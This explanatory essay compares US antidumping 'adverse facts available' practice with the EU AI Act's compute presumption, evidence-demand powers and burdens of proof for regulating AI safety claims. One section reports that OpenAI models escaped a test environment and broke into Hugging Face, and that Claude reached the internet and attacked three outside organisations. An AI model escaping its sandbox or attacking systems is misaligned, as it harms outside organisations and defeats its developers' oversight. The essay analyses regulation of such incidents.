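The US Department of Commerce applied adverse facts available to Unicatch, a Taiwanese maker of steel nails, in a review covering 2015 and 2016. Unicatch had to reconcile its reported costs with its accounts so that Commerce could check whether the company had left out any costs. According to Trade Law Daily's *CAFC Upholds Use of AFA on Nail Exporter and Use of Petition* (2024), Unicatch did not dispute that its reconciliation was incomplete.

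Commerce gave Unicatch the 78.17% rate alleged in the petition. After a court sent the case back, Commerce calculated a margin of zero for another producer, Pro-Team, from that company's own data. It gave exporters it had not examined, such as Hor Liang, the simple average of the two rates, according to the trade court's opinion on FindLaw.

| Company | Basis of the rate | Rate | Duty on $100,000 of nails |
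|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Team | Its own data | 0% | $0 |
| Unicatch | The petition, as adverse facts | 78.17% | $78,170 |
| Hor Liang | Average of the other two | 39.09% | $39,090 |

A margin of 78.17% implies that nails sold for $10 in the United States had a normal value of almost $18. To corroborate this margin, Commerce pointed to two of Pro-Team's sales with higher margins. The appeals court accepted this in August 2024. But Pro-Team's overall margin was zero, so those two sales show only that such a margin was possible on an individual sale, and they are poor evidence of what Unicatch's average would have been.

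Hor Liang's rate is harder to defend. Commerce had not chosen Hor Liang for examination, so the rate penalized it for a failure that was not its own. Commerce later replaced the simple average with a weighted one that also included a third examined company, but that company's rate was also based on adverse facts, according to the U.S. Court of International Trade's decision in *Pro-Team Coil Nail Enter., Inc. v. United States* (2022).

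Commerce can also build an adverse rate from the investigation's own data. Howard describes a Russian case in which Commerce set aside aberrant margins and then took the highest remaining margin on any single sale by an examined company. The resulting rate was 122.93%, more than eight times the 14.91% that applied to all other exporters. Commerce did not have to corroborate the figure because it came from the investigation.

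### How often, and how high

Such gaps used to be common. Moore and Fox (2008), in *Why Don't Foreign Firms Cooperate in U.S. Antidumping Investigations?*, found that 37% of the foreign firms in investigations between 1995 and 2002 received margins based on facts available. Duties averaged 87% for firms that did not cooperate and 31% for those that did. If each firm counts equally, the uncooperative ones raised the overall average to about 52%:

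*0.37 × 87% + 0.63 × 31% ≈ 52%*

The penalty for not cooperating accounts for only part of the 56-point difference. Firms that dump heavily have less to gain from disclosing their data, so some of the uncooperative firms would have received high rates anyway. The figures also predate the 2015 amendments.

The average American dumping margin rose from about 15% in the early 1980s to over 60% by 2000. Blonigen (2006), in *Evolving Discretionary Practices of U.S Antidumping Activity*, attributes most of the rise to Commerce's discretionary practices. He estimates that legal changes agreed in international trade talks cut the baseline margin by 20 percentage points, but that "increasingly punitive" use of this discretion had almost cancelled the cut by 2000. Kim and Roh (2022), in *US Anti-Dumping Practices Evolving against Market Economies*, report much higher margins for market economies after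 2015, but their case studies mostly concern other methods and so provide little evidence of how much adverse facts contributed.

Some of the highest rates combine adverse facts with a presumption. For countries such as China, Commerce presumes that the government controls every exporter and assigns a single rate to all those that don't prove their independence. This rate is often based on adverse facts, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit noted in *Bosun Tools Co., Ltd. v. United States* (2022). In a case involving the exporter Double Coin, published by FindLaw, the China-wide rate was 210.48%. An exporter could owe that rate for failing to prove its independence, even if it was other companies that had withheld the data.

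### Whether the tool is a punishment

Ikenson calls Commerce "judge, jury, and executioner" in these cases, and says it also advises the American industries that bring them. He mainly criticizes a different 2015 amendment, which lets Commerce recalculate a company's costs even when the company has cooperated. That power may also make adverse facts less effective, because a producer has less reason to answer honestly if Commerce may reject its figures anyway.

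The argument for adverse facts is that companies could otherwise benefit by withholding data. Suppose Commerce gave every producer that didn't respond the 31% average for cooperating firms. A producer that knew its true margin was 60% would stay silent and get a margin 29 points lower. According to the official statement on the 1994 law, adverse inferences are meant to ensure that a company does not get "a more favorable result by failing to cooperate" than by cooperating fully.

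That purpose would justify a rate slightly above 60% for this producer. But Commerce does not know the true margin, so it needs a rate high enough to deter almost any company from staying silent, and it will overcharge many of those that stay silent anyway. Some will stay silent because answering is expensive. Suppose a small exporter sells $200,000 of goods a year to the United States, with a true margin of 20% and an adverse rate of 80%. Cooperating would save it $120,000 a year in duties. If completing the questionnaire would cost $300,000 in legal and accounting fees, the exporter may reasonably ignore it and give up the American market, even though it has little to hide.

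There is a strong case for drawing some adverse inference, but a much weaker one for applying the highest available rate to a company that tried to answer and failed. The 2015 amendments give Commerce more freedom than it needs in such cases.

### Limits under world trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO), through which governments settle trade disputes, limits how the US can use adverse facts available. Article 6.8 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement (formally the *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI*) lets authorities base decisions on the facts available when a company does not provide necessary information within a reasonable period.

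Under Annex II, the authority should also specify in detail what information it wants and warn the company what will happen if it does not answer. It should use verifiable and timely information even if it is imperfect, so long as the company did its best. If it rejects evidence, it should explain why and let the company respond. It should treat a petition with "special circumspection". Even so, a company that withholds information may get a less favourable result.

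South Korea tested these limits in dispute DS539 by challenging US decisions on steel and electrical transformers. Commerce had used adverse facts to set duties of up to 60.81%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Steel Industry's Favorable US Export Outlook*. The US government argued in the USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2020) that "sophisticated, well-represented" companies had repeatedly decided not to cooperate.

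A WTO panel ruled mostly for Korea in January 2021. It held that authorities must select reasonable replacements for the missing information and may not select facts to punish a company. They do not have to choose the facts most favourable to the company.

The WTO panel found many breaches. Commerce had not told Hyundai Steel clearly enough what it wanted, even though the company repeatedly raised difficulties with the request. In a subsidy case, Commerce had rejected information from the steelmaker POSCO solely because the information missed a deadline, without considering whether it had still arrived within a reasonable time. By the panel's reasoning, Commerce should at least have considered Nippon's conversion factor. The panel also found that Commerce had used margins based on facts available to set the ceiling for transformer makers it had not examined, which is close to what happened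 to Hor Liang.

Korea lost its broadest claim, that Commerce had an unwritten rule of automatically choosing the worst facts. Korea submitted a database of 319 determinations but discussed only a few in detail, and the panel found that Commerce had given some analysis in many of the decisions before it.

In a post republished by WITA, trade lawyer Terence Stewart objected that the panel had substituted its own view of the facts for Commerce's, although the agreement requires panels to respect an unbiased and objective evaluation. The United States appealed in March 2021. But the WTO's appeals body has not heard a case since 2019 (Pahis 2024, *Appeals after the Appellate Body*), so the ruling has no final legal effect. The US Trade Representative's page on the dispute, *Anti-Dumping and Countervailing Duties on Certain Products and the Use of Facts*, lists it as pending.

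Even a final ruling would not bind American courts. In October 2024 the trade court held that when a federal statute conflicts with world trade rules, "the statute wins" (Trade Law Daily, 2024).

### Why the system works in practice

Commerce can run this system without a subpoena partly because it asks for specific figures by a set date. Nippon knew which number Commerce wanted and when, so the court could judge whether the company had tried hard enough to find it. The Hyundai Steel dispute was less clear because Commerce had not explained its request properly, which made it hard to say that the company had refused to answer.

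Commerce needs a margin for every company it examines, and if one company's data are missing, it can enter a default rate such as 78.17% and finish the review. The International Trade Commission has the same statutory power but rarely uses it. The Commission decides whether imports injure an American industry, so its decisions affect every company in the industry, as a trade court judgment quoted in *Striking a Balance* explains. An adverse inference against one company that did not respond would therefore also harm companies that cooperated.

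Courts limit the agency's discretion. Ikenson counts dozens of cases a year in which they send Commerce's decisions back, and takes this as evidence of routine abuse, but it also shows that companies can win. In 2024 Nippon Steel persuaded the U.S. Court of International Trade that Commerce had been wrong to draw an adverse inference over missing data on resales by the company's affiliates. But winning takes years, and the court was still ruling in 2026 on that review, which Commerce had opened in December 2019.

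## The EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk and its powers to demand evidence

The EU AI Act presumes that the largest AI models are among the most capable, and lets the European Commission demand evidence from their developers. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Unlike the US Department of Commerce, the Commission has no express power to make unfavourable assumptions when evidence is missing.

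These rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and usually power chatbots and AI agents. They apply to any developer that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### The computing threshold

If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point) to train a model, Article 51 presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that has them counts as a model with systemic risk, and Article 55 also requires its developer to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the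 model and its hardware against theft and attack.

For most language models, a simple formula gives the approximate amount of computation:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the numerical settings a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same text takes 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, so the presumption does not apply.

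In the insulin pump example, the patient could prove the basic fact from her hospital records. Here the developer also holds the records of the basic fact, so Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. This is reasonable because companies plan such training runs long in advance. A developer that stays silent takes a risk, because the Commission can also make its own estimate. If the Commission learns that a company ran 20,000 chips for 100 days, with each chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, it can calculate a total of about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

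The threshold is a fixed number, but the most advanced models keep improving, so crossing it becomes weaker evidence that a model matches them. Suppose 10 models exceed the threshold at first and 8 of them match the best. Two years later, 100 models exceed it and 15 match the best. The presumption would then be correct for 15% of the models it covers, down from 80%. The Commission can change the threshold, and should do so if it wants the presumption to track the definition.

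A developer may also reach the same capabilities with less computation. Article 51 lets the European Commission designate such a model by decision as posing systemic risk, but the Commission must then justify the designation. According to its guidance, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules on high-risk AI systems. The presumption had applied since August 2025, and the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), still refers to the Commission's power to adjust the Article 51 thresholds. It also leaves unchanged Articles 91, 92 and 101, which contain the evidence powers and fines.

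### What a developer must show

Article 52(2) lets a developer contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by submitting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not pose systemic risks. If the developer cannot demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments and the model keeps its classification. The developer therefore bears the burden of persuasion, as under North Dakota's rule on presumptions.

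The presumption concerns capabilities and the rebuttal concerns risks, but the two are connected because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. A developer whose model used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations inefficiently might submit test results showing that it performs far below the leading models. That should be a good argument if the tests are broad and repeatable. A promise to release the model only to trusted customers would probably be a weak argument, since that is a business decision and not a characteristic of the model. Article 52 does not suspend the extra duties while the Commission considers the arguments.

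The phrase "sufficiently substantiated arguments" also appears in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms. In *ByteDance v Commission* (T-1077/23), decided in July 2024, the EU's General Court considered what a company must show to meet this standard. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, met the thresholds for being presumed a gatekeeper, including a worldwide market value of at least €75 billion and at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It argued that most of its value came from China, that it had no network of connected services as its rivals did, and that TikTok was a challenger to Facebook and Instagram.

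The court dismissed the case. It reasoned that ByteDance's worldwide value and TikTok's many European users reflected ByteDance's financial strength and its ability to make money from those users. It also noted that TikTok had grown within a few years to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram, so it was no longer just a challenger. ByteDance bore the burden of producing evidence that called the presumption into question with a high degree of plausibility. ByteDance then appealed to the Court of Justice.

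| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basic fact | Company value or turnover, and numbers of users | Computation used in training |
| Presumed fact | The company meets the conditions for a gatekeeper | The model has high-impact capabilities |
| What the company must do | Manifestly call the presumption into question | Demonstrate that the model does not present systemic risks |
| If its arguments are strong | The Commission may open a market investigation | The model escapes the classification |

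The judgment is a useful but imperfect guide to the AI Act. ByteDance's arguments only had to justify a closer look, whereas an AI developer's arguments have to settle the matter, which suggests a stricter test for the developer. Two other differences suggest a more lenient test. The AI Act does not include the word "manifestly", and one figure about training is weaker evidence about a model than several figures about users and revenue are about a platform. The court's treatment of context probably applies most directly to the AI Act. An AI developer that points to a weakness in its model would have to explain why the weakness makes systemic risk unlikely, as ByteDance had to explain why its Chinese revenue mattered in Europe.

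Outsiders may learn little about such arguments. The developer sends them to the Commission with its notification, and the Act only requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. If a model known to exceed the threshold is missing from that list, a successful rebuttal is one possible reason.

### Presumptions that help the developer

The Act also contains presumptions in the developer's favour. Under Article 40, a developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. The presumption applies only after the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

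If a standard set out how to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks, a developer that ran those tests properly would not have to prove that they were adequate. The Commission would have to show a breach despite the tests. But if the standard did not cover theft of the model, the developer would still have to show that its security against theft was adequate.

This presumption is safer than the English presumption that a computer works, because the developer must first show that it followed the standard. But the Commission still needs a way to check this.

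The EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because standards were late. Under the amendments, the Commission must request standards "without undue delay". A high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, rather than only being presumed to meet them.

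Until a standard exists for general-purpose models, developers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The current code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Recital 41 of the amendments (Council of the EU, 2026) states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission can therefore find that a developer's measures fall short without first having to rebut a presumption.

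The difference may be small in everyday supervision, because the AI Office will mostly ask whether a signatory kept its commitments. It would matter more in a dispute over a fine. Suppose a developer ran every test it had committed to, but its agent still broke into another company's computers. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard, it could insist that the Commission prove a breach of the Act, whereas under the code of practice alone it could offer the tests as evidence of compliance, but they would have no special legal weight.

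### Requests, evaluations and fines

| Provision | What it allows | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Requests for the documents the Act requires and other necessary information | To assess whether the developer complies |
| Article 92 | Evaluations of the model itself | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
| Article 101 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | After an intentional or negligent breach, including a failure to answer or give access |

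An information request under Article 91 must state its purpose, what information the Commission wants and by when. That should avoid the vagueness that caused trouble in the Hyundai Steel dispute, but the Commission still has to know what to ask for. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. Through these, an employee could tell the Commission about a test that no request had mentioned.

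The detailed procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). It lets the Commission demand much more than a chance to chat with the model:

- access through a programming interface, which lets evaluators send the model thousands of test questions automatically
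- the model's weights (its learned parameters) and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while the model is working

The access can include everything the developer's own employees can use. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission may set a minimum speed. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise the developer could learn which tests the Commission uses and prepare its next model for them.

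These powers are less useful for finding out what happened on one day last summer. Testing a model now may show that it can break out of a sealed environment, but not who noticed when it did, or what they did next. Those facts are in logs and internal messages, which the Commission must ask for under Article 91.

### Experts and trade secrets

Evaluations at this level require scarce skills. Of the 140 staff in the Commission's AI Office, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, and it can appoint panel members or other outside experts to carry out an evaluation.

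When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI developers, including the developer's competitors, over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but many of the people with the most experience of testing advanced models gained it by working for the companies that build them. Fortunately, the regulation doesn't automatically disqualify experts who have such contracts. The developer can object to an expert, and experts must keep the developer's secrets and follow security procedures.

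The developer cannot refuse access merely because its weights are valuable trade secrets, but it gets protection against their disclosure. The Commission may ask it to mark its business secrets, justify each claim and supply a version with the secrets removed. If the developer does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. This default resembles an adverse inference, but it affects only who may see the information and does not allow the Commission to conclude that the developer broke the law.

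### The right to answer

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can ask for more time, but the Commission need not consider anything that arrives after the deadline. It could therefore disregard a submission that came three days late, as US authorities did with Nippon Steel's conversion factor.

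The developer can also see the Commission's file once it has the preliminary findings. It receives every document the findings mention, with other parties' secrets blacked out. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the documents without redactions, provided they do not share the contents with the developer. The developer has no right to see the Commission's internal papers.

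These safeguards strongly protect a company facing a fine, but the procedure gives the company's victims much less. A business whose servers an AI agent attacked has no right under the regulation to read the file. The only outsider with a specific right to comment is a company that built a product on the model and complained to the Commission. The Commission must hear that company's views before closing the case. Someone seeking compensation would need a disclosure order from a civil court.

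The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each information request restarts that period, up to a total of ten years excluding time in court, so a developer gains little by answering slowly.

### Refusing to cooperate

No provision of the AI Act or Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission infer a breach from a developer's refusal to cooperate with its inquiries into a general-purpose model. The Commission can fine the developer for the refusal itself, or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. To fine the developer for poor risk assessment, however, it must still establish that the assessment was poor.

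The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation of 2022 contains a harsher rule, which gives the Commission its own version of the American "facts available" power. The AI Act has no such clause. Companies under investigation also have some protection against incriminating themselves. In the *Orkem* judgment of 1989, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and documents in a competition case but could not compel a company to admit a breach. A similar limit would probably apply under the AI Act.

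A refusal could still indirectly damage a developer's case. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which is hard to do if it refuses to produce its risk assessments. That comes close to putting the burden of proof on the developer, though only for those that stay outside the code. A developer that signed the code and then withheld its test logs would be in a stronger position, which seems the wrong way round if those logs are the evidence that it broke its commitments.

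The fine may not always be large enough to make a developer hand over the evidence. For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The same maximum applies to hiding a risk assessment and to failing to make one. If the hidden documents would lead the Commission to take the model off the EU market, at a cost to the developer of €3 billion, refusing to hand them over could be cheaper.

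The Commission can make that strategy riskier. Article 93 lets it restrict or withdraw a model where necessary and appropriate. In urgent cases, Regulation 2026/1755 also lets it order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. These measures require a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning one that looks justified at first sight. A prima facie finding is easier to reach than a final one, but it still requires some evidence, which the developer may be withholding.

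The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office stronger powers over certain AI systems, such as a chatbot or agent that a company builds on its own model. The AI Office can inspect premises in the EU, order a company to retain data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it complies. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day, and the total would pass €600 million after 219 days. For models, Articles 91 and 92 contain no equivalent retention order, and Article 101 provides for fines but not daily penalties. It is hard to see why a company should face more pressure to hand over evidence about its chatbot than about the model it runs on.

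### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers in the EU, reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

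Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some had not published the required summary of their training data, and others had ignored informal questions.

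She did not name the recipients, but said some developers had received no request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission. If a company does not answer a request, Euractiv explains, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine. The text of Article 101 is stricter, allowing a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

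A second set of requests concerned two incidents from that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) dates these requests to October. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

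The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records that the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that escape control. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that on the same day Virkkunen described the existing rules as adequate for rogue agents.

Lawyers who spoke about the case in October doubted that the rules applied, because both incidents happened during testing. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. This argument is strong if the agents ran on unreleased models. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, not for a laboratory test from which agents escaped into the real world.

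The Commission has a good argument that the exclusion no longer applies if the developer had already released the model. Article 55 also requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model, so a new version under test might not count as unreleased. Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act, which suggests that OpenAI thought the Act was relevant.

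Even if the lawyers are right, the incidents could count as evidence. Suppose a model escapes during a developer's test in June, and the developer releases it in September with a risk assessment that rates escape as very unlikely. The Act would cover the September assessment even if it did not cover the June test, so the Commission would have good reason to ask for the June logs, which would show whether the developer had assessed the risk honestly.

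Whether the Commission has authority to regulate what the developers did may depend on details that only they can supply, such as which model was running and whether customers could already use it. So the Commission needs evidence from the developers to find out whether it has that authority.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the incidents might amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

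The Commission can already demand evidence without opening proceedings, and opening them would not mean that it had found a breach. It would still have to send the companies its preliminary findings and consider their answers. A fine for an incomplete reply might be easier to justify than one for the incidents themselves, because the Commission would only have to show that a company had left out something it asked for. The companies could argue that the Commission had no right to ask about tests the Act does not cover, and the EU courts would probably have to decide.

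## Using these rules in the regulatory review of AI safety claims

An AI developer can release a general-purpose model in the EU without the Commission's permission, so the Commission has to find the evidence that something is wrong with it. In several other industries, a company must persuade a regulator before it can sell a product.

### Who has to prove what before a release

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug. By law, the FDA must refuse approval if the company's tests do not show that the drug is safe, or if the application contains too little information to decide. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hearing rules likewise put the burden of proof on the applicant for a reactor licence. An applicant that withholds a requested study leaves a gap in its own evidence, so a presumption against the applicant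 would add little.

Neither the burden of proof nor a presumption helps the regulator if an application omits evidence but looks complete. A drug company could run ten trials and submit only the eight that went well. The FDA would not notice the omission unless it already knew about the other two, which is one reason American law now makes companies register most clinical trials. Volkswagen's diesels passed certification for years because the agencies did not know what to ask about.

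EU chemicals law is a little different, although its best-known article is titled "No data, no market". Under the REACH regulation of 2006, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and submit data. At that stage, the European Chemicals Agency checks that the file is complete, not that the substance is safe, so the company's duty is closer to a burden of production. The company must also persuade the Commission to authorise a substance's use, but only for the most worrying substances, such as certain carcinogens.

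Without such a duty, a regulator can have trouble getting test data, as American chemicals law shows. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency generally had to find that an existing chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that people had substantial exposure to it, before it could order tests, but it often needed test data to make the finding. In 2016, Congress made it easier for the agency to order tests.

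AI developers in the United States are closer to the old chemical makers than to drug companies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois built around transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are documents explaining how a developer assesses and limits severe risks. These laws do not require a developer to convince the state that its model is safe before releasing it. However, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that the Trump administration already operates something like an approval system in practice, which a bill now before Congress would formalise.

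A presumption could change the outcome where developers can release models without prior approval. Suppose a regulator may block a model only if it shows that the model can break into well-defended computer systems by itself. The developer has tested this and refuses to hand over the results. Without a presumption, the regulator has no evidence to justify blocking the model, so the release goes ahead. A presumption would let the regulator rely on the refusal as grounds for blocking it.

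### Claims in advertisements

Advertising law falls between requiring prior approval and allowing free release. Since a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn lotion, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required American advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. Advertisers don't need permission to publish, but an advertiser that had no evidence when it published has broken the law, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

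How much evidence counts as reasonable depends partly on the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one and the cost of the research. In court, the advertiser must say what evidence it relied on, and the FTC must then prove that this evidence was inadequate. In 2025 the agency acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was only 53% accurate on general text in independent testing.

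A developer's statement that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons is a claim of the same kind. The FTC could ask for the test behind it, and a developer without one would risk liability even if nobody proved that the true figure was lower. A statement like "We take safety seriously" is too vague to test, so the rule gives a cautious developer a reason to publish fewer specific claims.

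CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, as part of an inquiry into possible breaches of consumer protection law. A court can enforce such a subpoena, but a subpoena does not establish that a company broke the law. The FTC also has no general power to stop a company from releasing a model.

### How sure a regulator needs to be

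Civil courts treat their two possible mistakes as equally bad, but a regulator deciding on a release may face very unequal ones. Suppose that wrongly blocking a safe model costs 1 and wrongly allowing a dangerous one costs 9, in whatever units the regulator uses. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, allowing it has an expected cost of 9*p* and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Blocking is cheaper when:

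*9p > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + 9) = 10%*

An inference far too weak to establish liability can therefore justify withholding permission. In the example where companies also kept many good results secret, silence raised the probability of a defect only from 30% to 36%, which is too low to win a civil case but well above this regulator's 10% threshold. The starting 30% was also above the threshold, so the regulator would have blocked the product before the company refused to answer.

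A developer's refusal to disclose test results matters when the regulator's initial estimate of the probability of danger is below the threshold for blocking a model. Suppose that estimate is 5%. If developers withhold bad results four times as often as good ones, a refusal raises the probability to about 17%, which is enough to block the model. If they withhold bad results only a third more often, it rises to about 7%, and the regulator should allow the model. The table shows how strong the evidence from a refusal has to be under other assumptions about costs.

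| Cost of wrongly allowing, if wrongly blocking costs 1 | Block when the probability of danger exceeds | Likelihood ratio that silence needs, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 19 |
| 4 | 20% | 4.75 |
| 9 | 10% | 2.1 |
| 19 | 5% | Just above 1 |
| 99 | 1% | None, since the regulator would block anyway |

The threshold depends almost entirely on the first column, which people will disagree about. A developer could point out that its model finds treatments or repairs insecure software, so a wrong refusal causes deaths too. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the regulator should use the same 50% as a court. However, a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded, so the same capability deserves a lower threshold when the model can be downloaded. Officials also have a bias, because the public blames them more readily for an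 accident than for a delayed cure.

A regulator can delay a release as well as permit or refuse it, which strengthens the case for acting on a developer's silence. Suppose that a month's wait carries a loss of 0.1 and that the withheld results would settle whether the model is dangerous. Waiting is better than releasing the model if 9*p* exceeds 0.1, meaning the probability of danger, *p*, is above about 1.1%. Waiting is also better than a permanent block unless danger is more than 90% likely. On these numbers, the right response to a missing test is nearly always to hold the release until the test arrives. This no longer holds if the wait is long or the test would settle little.

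### Legal limits on presumptions by regulators

A regulator that can delay a release can often also impose fines, and a company facing a fine has stronger rights. Under *Orkem* (case 374/87), the European Commission can demand documents, even incriminating ones, but not an admission. So a regulator can probably demand existing test logs, but it might not be able to demand an answer to "Why did you ignore the risk?" American companies have less protection, because the US Supreme Court has refused them the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906).

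Presuming guilt from silence goes a step further. The European Court of Human Rights allows presumptions even in criminal cases if they stay within reasonable limits. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), a man had collected a trunk at a Paris airport, and it turned out to contain cannabis. French customs law presumed from his possession that he was smuggling. The court found no violation because the French judges had weighed the evidence and left him a possible defence. A presumption against a silent AI developer might be upheld on the same reasoning. It would be easier to defend if the regulator used it only to decide whether to grant permission, and proved any breach in the ordinary way before imposing a fine.

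Section 556(d) of title 5 of the US Code, which governs formal agency hearings, also limits American agencies. It provides that "the proponent of a rule or order has the burden of proof" unless a statute provides otherwise. The Department of Labor used to award benefits to miners with lung disease when the evidence was evenly balanced. The Supreme Court struck down this practice in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), holding that "burden of proof" in section 556(d) means the burden of persuasion, so a miner must lose when the evidence is evenly balanced.

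A developer that applies for a licence is the proponent of the order, so the section puts the burden on the developer, as a cautious regulator would want. But if the agency wants to withdraw a model that is already on sale, the agency is the proponent. It could not use a presumption it created to force the developer to disprove the danger.

An agency could still shift the burden of production. A federal appeals court allowed this in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Department of Transportation* (1997), where the department presumed that a shipper had not properly inspected a railway tank car if someone later found a loose closure on it. The court required a rational connection between the loose closure and the failure to inspect properly. For AI, an agency would need evidence that developers who withhold a particular test usually have something to hide, and there are too few developers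 for good statistics. Congress could avoid both problems by writing the presumption into a statute.

### Evidence that is secret, missing or never created

Some evidence about AI models is dangerous to share. A full record of how a model broke into a test network might teach others to do it, and the model's weights are worth stealing. These risks give developers a good argument against publishing such evidence, but a weaker one against letting a few vetted people read it on the developer's premises. California's SB 53 goes partway toward such restricted access. It lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but requires them to describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing the law to matter well outside the state.

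A government can also leak evidence or have it stolen, and each new reader adds some risk. A regulator should therefore request only the documents it needs, even if it has the power to demand all of them.

A presumption against the developer makes little sense for evidence that nobody has, such as a study of how a million copies of a model would behave when working together. A regulator may still refuse permission because the uncertainty is too great, but it should give that as its reason and not suggest that the developer is hiding evidence.

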